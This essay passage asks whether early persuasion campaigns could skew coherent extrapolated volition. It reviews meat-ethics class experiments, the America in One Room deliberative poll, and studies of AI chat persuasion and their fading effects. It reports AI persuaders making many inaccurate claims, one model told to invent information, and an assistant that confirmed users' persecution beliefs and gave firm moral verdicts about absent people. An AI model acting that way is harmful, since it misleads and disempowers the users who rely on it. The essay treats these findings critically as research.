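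The comparison still has weaknesses. Assignment was close to random in the spring courses but not in the autumn ones. The researchers did not plan the analysis of receipts in advance, because they didn't know what the data would look like. All the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians who knew what the researchers were testing, and some told the students about their own diets. The students had no reading in defence of eating meat, although the assistants presented arguments on both sides in the discussion.

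In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer set out to repeat and extend the finding with 730 students. All of them read Rachels and discussed him for 50 minutes. Only half also watched a video with factory farm footage, so that the study could begin to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the footage.

The original experiment did not establish what caused the effect. Some students may have accepted Rachels's argument, while others may have been upset by the video or wanted the approval of a likeable vegetarian teaching assistant. The difference matters for CEV because an AI could put Rachels's argument to everyone but would not necessarily simulate a friendly discussion with that teaching assistant.

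Schwitzgebel and colleagues didn't test whether the class affected only when students reached their views. They could have done so by teaching the charity group the same class afterwards and checking whether the two groups then agreed, but they were studying whether ethics teaching changes behaviour at all.

They also chose a favourable subject. Students' opinions about meat varied widely and were probably unstable, while philosophers who write about the subject mostly agree that it would be better to eat less factory-farmed meat. So you would expect good reflection to move students in one direction, if it moved them at all. A class on wild animals could move thoughtful students in opposite directions, and whoever chose the reading would have more influence over which direction they moved.

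### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polling loosely resembles the fourth of CEV's conditions, that people had "grown up farther together". Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss an issue with balanced information, and survey them again. They don't ask the group to reach a consensus, and participants answer confidentially.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. It brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and the researchers also surveyed a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. People with different political views had checked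 the briefing materials for balance.

Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals under discussion. By the end, the two parties' average positions had moved closer together on 20 of them. Republican opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democratic opinion shifted by as much on the most ambitious plans for redistributing wealth. Opinion in the control group hardly changed.

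Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The averages for the participants were:

| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
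| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

A little under a third of the average change on immigration remained. Nearly all of the small change on health care remained, but almost none of the change on the economy did. The long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to "wash out" once Fishkin and his co-authors allowed for changes in the control group.

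In October 2020, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* attributes this to greater political engagement, especially among people in the middle of the policy scale. However, the participants were already somewhat more liberal than the control group at the start, and more likely to have continued their education past high school. A statistical model that accounted for such differences still underestimated support for Biden among participants in the middle, so the differences probably don't explain the whole gap, but they make its size an unreliable measure of the weekend's effect.

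The immediate results give some support to the view that reflection makes people's starting points matter less. Democrats and Republicans had spent years hearing different arguments, and a few days of shared discussion brought them closer. But they still didn't agree on everything, and we can't tell from the experiment whether another month would have closed the remaining gap or uncovered disagreements about values that no discussion could resolve.

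The return to earlier opinions is harder to interpret. The participants went home to their usual friends and media during a bitter election campaign, so we can't conclude that further thought changed their minds back. Fishkin and his co-authors say that it doesn't matter much if opinions revert after a public consultation, because the consultation is meant to show what people think when they have just heard the competing arguments. One can act on their recommendation before they forget why they made it. An AI running CEV could make the same argument about its extrapolation, which doesn't need to describe what people would believe after returning to their ordinary lives.

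Given this reversion, a campaigner who holds one successful event long before launch may have little lasting effect on people's policy opinions. She might do better to change their habits or who they spend time with. If deliberation does make people more engaged in politics, that would be a lasting change that doesn't depend on remembering a particular argument.

Discussion may also change opinions that information alone can't. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who got only the briefing materials changed their opinions little or not at all. If this holds more generally, an AI that supplied missing facts without modelling any discussion might leave the effects of earlier campaigns largely intact.

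### Persuasion by conversational AI

The campaigner in the original example had ten years and human helpers. She could now also use AI systems to hold persuasive conversations with many people at once. Researchers have recently measured how well such conversations work and how long the effects last.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader about it, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and participants didn't know which. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

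The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
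| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

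In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to people's behavior, though only £1 was at stake.

### How long the effects lasted

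Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and his co-authors collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance.

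*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three earlier experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about 707 political issues. One month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. The 2026 experiments used different models and fewer issues, so one can't join the two results into a single curve, but both suggest that some of the effect of a single conversation lasts for months.

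These figures give a campaigner who talks to people only once a reason to wait until just before launch. A conversation in the last days would have nearly seven times as large an effect on the starting population at launch as one held five to ten months earlier. She could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody knows yet whether this would maintain the effect, strengthen it or annoy them.

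But extrapolation may affect a newly persuaded opinion differently than time does. The researchers gave no new balanced arguments to the participants who drifted back towards their old opinions, and many of them had probably forgotten most of what the AI told them. The AI running CEV could remind them of everything and then give them the other side. An experiment would need to test whether that would leave the full 12.9-point effect, the remaining 1.9 points or nothing.

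### Whether the AI persuaded people by informing them

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply. In the first experiment, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

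The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Asking a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Some techniques that many people expect to be powerful did worse than the simple request, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values.

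This looks like reason-giving influence, since people can assess a factual claim and reject it, but some of the claims were false and people were bad at noticing. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted the effect of a conversation better than the number of accurate claims did.

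In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and his co-authors rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training that rewarded persuasive replies also made some models slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that nearly 30% of claims would be inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

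The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and his co-authors told one model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims gave no detectable advantage after adjusting for the total number of claims. The models may have become less accurate because they made so many claims.

It isn't yet clear why a larger number of claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possibilities, which would have different consequences for an extrapolation:

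- Each claim may add a little to the case. An AI running CEV could then correct the false claims, supply the true ones that favour the other side, and see what remains.
- With more claims, a person may be more likely to hear the one argument that moves her. If that argument is sound, the AI would probably have found it too, and the campaign changed only the timing.
- People may take a large number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. Someone who learned that a machine could produce as many for the opposite view would have a reason to discount that impression.

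In each case, the effect looks easier for an extrapolation to repeat or remove than the effect of joining a group of friends. That is mildly reassuring for people who worry about a last-minute campaign by AI. But the reassurance assumes that the AI running CEV can separate what people learned from the impression the conversation left on them, and that the conversation hasn't led to other changes in the meantime.

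The experiments also measured agreement with policies, which depends on both beliefs and values. Someone may come to favour a policy because she now thinks it will work, without caring about anything new. A campaigner who wants people to value wild animals for the first time has to change their values, and these experiments don't show that a 14-minute conversation can do that.

Participants were also paid for their attention. Outside an experiment, few people may be willing to spend fifteen minutes reading an AI's arguments about policy. But many people already discuss their lives with AI systems at length, without any persuader arranging it.

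### Assistants in everyday use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations with the potential to disempower people. In some, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it gave definitive moral judgments about people who weren't there, or wrote entire personal messages on matters involving the user's values, and users appeared to send these messages word for word.

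Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people discussed relationships and how to live. The potential for disempowerment also increased over the period studied.

A small proportion can still add up to many people. If 100 million users each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would produce 10,000 severe cases every week. This calculation is hypothetical, and some people would be counted in more than one week. But an assistant used this widely could affect the population that coherent extrapolated volition starts from without anybody running a campaign.

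Such an effect resembles the influences that Tomasik thought an AI would have no principled reason to undo, though it isn't strictly early persuasion, because nobody set out to change the users' values. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her brother was wrong to put their mother in a care home, and it firmly says he was. She stops speaking to him, and over the next few years comes to think that anyone who makes that choice is selfish. An extrapolation of her values would then start from a moral view that she might never have formed if the assistant had asked her what her brother was facing.

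Sharma and his co-authors observed conversations, so they can't tell us how often this happens. They had no comparison group of people who asked friends instead, and didn't follow users to see whether their values had changed. A firm answer from an assistant might also be harmless if the user has already made up her mind, or better than the advice an angry relative would have given her.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The ratings don't show what users would think on reflection, after learning how the assistant had affected them. But they are a reason for designers to be wary of using people's approval to decide which influences an extrapolation should count.
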